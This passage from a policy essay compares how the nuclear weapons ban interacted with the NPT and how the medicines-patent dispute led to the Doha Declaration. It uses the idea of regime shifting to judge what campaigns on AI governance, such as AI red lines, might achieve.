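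The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them. Critics also wanted the ban to require the agency's Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. The ban requires only the older standard agreement, but members must keep any stricter inspection duties they had when they joined. SIPRI's *The NPT and the TPNW* points out that the ban is in one respect firmer than the NPT, which names no particular standard. Both treaties use the same agency, so the ban did not create a second set of inspectors.

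The treaties could still conflict. Article 18 of the ban preserves its members' duties under earlier agreements only where those duties are "consistent with the Treaty". A NATO country that joined would have to stop hosting American nuclear weapons, even if its allies thought it was obliged to host them.

The campaign took little time from other nuclear diplomacy. The three humanitarian conferences lasted two days each, and the 2017 negotiations took one week in March and 17 working days in June and July:

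3 × 2 + 5 + 17 = 28 working days.

This leaves out a UN working group that met in 2016, but a single NPT review conference takes about 20 working days. The nuclear powers also boycotted most of these meetings, so their arms control specialists remained free to negotiate with one another. There is little sign that the ban displaced work on preventing nuclear catastrophe.

There is also little sign so far that the treaty has reduced the danger. The five powers predicted in 2018 that it would not eliminate a single weapon, and no nuclear-armed state has given one up because of it. Sethi and Samudra report that China has added about a hundred warheads a year since 2023.

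The ban's supporters did get one idea into the last NPT draft, which recognised calls to help communities harmed by nuclear use and testing. The conference never adopted the draft. IPS's *Nuclear Nonproliferation Outcomes Stall in Backdrop of Geopolitical Strife* (2026) describes the recognition as a first for an NPT review, and campaigners credited civil society and the affected communities for it.

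### How the medicines dispute returned to the WTO

*Regime Shifting* (2004), by the legal scholar Laurence Helfer, gives the standard account of the medicines dispute. In the 1980s the United States and European governments wanted stronger protection for patents and copyright, but they had little prospect of enforcing it through the UN agency responsible for intellectual property. They moved the issue to trade negotiations, where they could offer access to their markets in return. Those negotiations produced the TRIPS agreement of 1994, which requires members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) to grant patents of at least 20 years on medicines. A country that breaks the agreement can face trade sanctions.

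TRIPS also lets a government issue a compulsory licence, which allows someone to make a patented product without the owner's consent in return for payment. Governments disagreed about when they could do this. After South Africa passed a law in 1997 to obtain cheaper medicines, about 40 drug companies sued it. HIV treatment then cost at least $10,000 per patient a year. In early 2001 the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered a generic version for about $350. On a yearly budget of $10 million, a health ministry could treat

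10,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 1,000 patients

at the old price, or

10,000,000 ÷ 350 ≈ 28,600 patients

at the new one.

Developing countries and groups such as Médecins Sans Frontières took the dispute to bodies whose job was to protect health or human rights:

1. In May 1999 the World Health Assembly, which governs the World Health Organization, urged governments to put public health first in their policies on medicines. It also gave the organisation a mandate to study the effects of trade agreements.
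2. In August 2000 a UN body of human rights experts warned of conflicts between TRIPS and economic and social rights.
3. In April 2001 the UN Commission on Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council later replaced, called access to medication during pandemics a fundamental part of the right to health. The vote was 52 to 0, and the United States abstained.
4. In June 2001 African governments brought the subject back to the WTO, which held a special discussion of patents and medicines.

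That November, trade ministers meeting in Qatar adopted the Doha Declaration on the TRIPS Agreement and Public Health. They agreed that TRIPS should not stop governments from protecting public health. Each government could decide on what grounds to issue a compulsory licence and what counted as a national emergency. The ministers also let the poorest countries wait until 2016 to protect drug patents.

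The declaration mentions public health many times but never mentions human rights. The human rights bodies seem to have contributed publicity and legitimacy, while the health bodies supplied terms that trade ministers were willing to use.

Other events also helped. The drug companies dropped their South African case in April 2001 after a public outcry, and in June the United States withdrew a WTO complaint about Brazil's patent law. In October, after letters containing anthrax killed several Americans, US officials threatened to override the patent on an antibiotic. This made it hard for them to argue that AIDS in Africa was not enough of an emergency to justify overriding patents. Developing countries might therefore have won something at Doha without first working through other forums, though probably with less preparation and fewer allies.

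They also won less than it first appeared. Most compulsory licences have to serve mainly the domestic market, which doesn't help a country that can't make its own drugs. WTO members agreed a way round this in 2003 and later made it permanent, but governments have seldom used it. The United States meanwhile wrote stricter patent rules into trade agreements with individual countries, moving the issue to negotiations where it had more bargaining power.

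The campaign led several UN bodies to study the same agreement and pass similar resolutions, but this duplication did not give drug companies a second set of duties. The work also required few extra staff, because the WTO, the World Health Organization and the UN human rights bodies are all in Geneva, and a small country's diplomats could cover several of them.

The dispute over medicine patents did not threaten any work on catastrophic risk. The closest equivalent was research into new medicines, which the patent system is meant to fund. Companies warned that weaker patents would reduce this research, but the Doha Declaration left the patents in force and clarified existing exceptions.

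### Why only one campaign changed the original rules

Supporters of both campaigns attempted regime shifting, hoping that rules made elsewhere would change the older regime. Three differences explain most of the contrast in results.

The WTO and the NPT review conferences both work by consensus, so opponents could block either demand. But if they did so at Doha, developing countries might withhold their agreement to a new round of trade negotiations, which the United States and the EU wanted after failing to start one in Seattle in 1999.

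The countries without nuclear weapons had nothing similar to withhold. After the parties extended the NPT indefinitely in 1995, these countries could no longer threaten to let it expire. If a review fails, the nuclear powers keep their weapons and the other parties must still keep their promise not to acquire any. A country could leave the NPT in protest, but its neighbours might then leave too, which would make it less safe.

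**Use in the old forum.** TRIPS already allowed compulsory licences, so WTO ministers could adopt the health bodies' reading without amending the agreement. The NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states, so it cannot be read as a complete ban on nuclear weapons. Those states also deny that the ban treaty contributes to customary law. Help for victims fits the NPT more easily, and it is the part of the ban treaty that entered the 2026 draft.

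Health ministers had a specific demand. They wanted confirmation that they could license a particular drug, which they could then do in their own countries. Supporters of the nuclear weapons ban wanted nine other governments to give up weapons that those governments consider essential to their security.

Helfer also describes a less hopeful kind of regime shifting, in which powerful governments may tolerate a debate in another forum as a safety valve, because it relieves pressure on them in the forum that matters. They might let a human rights body discuss AI red lines for years for the same reason.

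A treaty against the most dangerous AI, negotiated without the United States and China, would probably follow the nuclear pattern. A request that safety institutes publish their main findings would be closer to the medicines case, because it is specific and the institutes could comply without a new treaty. Its supporters would still need something to bargain with. The EU can bargain with access to its market, and the Netherlands and Japan with their chipmaking machines, but most countries that might back such a request have neither.

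The argument over the EU AI Act's Code of Practice broadly fits the medicines pattern, because campaigners relied on words already in the Act, made a specific demand and got part of what they wanted.

### Where the comparisons with AI fail

The campaigners against nuclear weapons relied mainly on humanitarian law, which limits how armies fight and which weapons they may use. The Council of Europe's AI convention belongs to human rights law, which governs how a state treats people in peace as well as war. The convention excludes national defence, which is almost the only subject of the nuclear ban.

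The two campaigns also addressed different subjects from most AI rights rules. Those who met in Oslo and Vienna discussed mass death, so humanitarian concern and catastrophic risk were the same subject. The nuclear case is therefore a fair guide to a campaign for AI red lines, or to a claim based on the right to life. It is much weaker evidence on whether rules on biased hiring software take effort away from safety testing.

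*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many of them stress the same differences between the two technologies. Governments controlled nuclear technology from the start, while private companies lead AI development. Inspectors can measure uranium, but software is easy to copy and hard to find. AI also has many ordinary uses, and no event like the bombing of Hiroshima has made governments agree about its danger.

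A government that joins the nuclear ban gives up its own weapons or plans for them, while one that joined an AI ban would have to control companies that can lobby it, move abroad or train a model without telling it. But AI companies need customers and investors, and people can sue them. Liability and compulsory assessments, both familiar tools of rights law, therefore give governments more influence over an AI laboratory than they would over a missile force.

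AI also has no equivalent of the NPT. Critics said the nuclear ban divided the NPT's members, but a rights instrument could not divide the members of a treaty on frontier models, because no such treaty exists. A rights treaty could still make a later safety treaty harder to negotiate. The nuclear record cannot show whether it would, because the NPT came nearly fifty years before the ban.

Hatz argues that the comparison is useful despite these differences, partly because it offers warnings. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan for international control of nuclear technology, but the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. China would probably respond similarly to a limit on computing power that kept American companies permanently ahead.

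The governance of AI and of nuclear weapons has also begun to overlap. At the 2026 NPT review, many countries supported a statement that humans must keep control of nuclear command systems. Sethi and Samudra report that Russia called the reference unnecessary, and it was removed from the text. Even a narrow, widely supported limit on AI can fail in such a forum if one nuclear power objects.

The medicines case resembles AI more closely in that private companies developed the drugs and governments regulated them. But campaigners wanted to loosen a rule so that more people could get drugs known to save lives, whereas preventing an AI catastrophe usually means tightening rules on a product that many people want. Patients were also dying in large numbers while ministers negotiated, which made the campaign more urgent than a warning about future models.

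Requests for access to chips are closer to the medicines dispute, since poorer countries again want technology that richer ones control. But the remedy for medicines would not work as well for chips. An Indian factory could copy an HIV drug once the law allowed it, whereas a country without advanced chip factories could not make an H200 even with a compulsory licence. The Doha Declaration also never obliged anyone to export.
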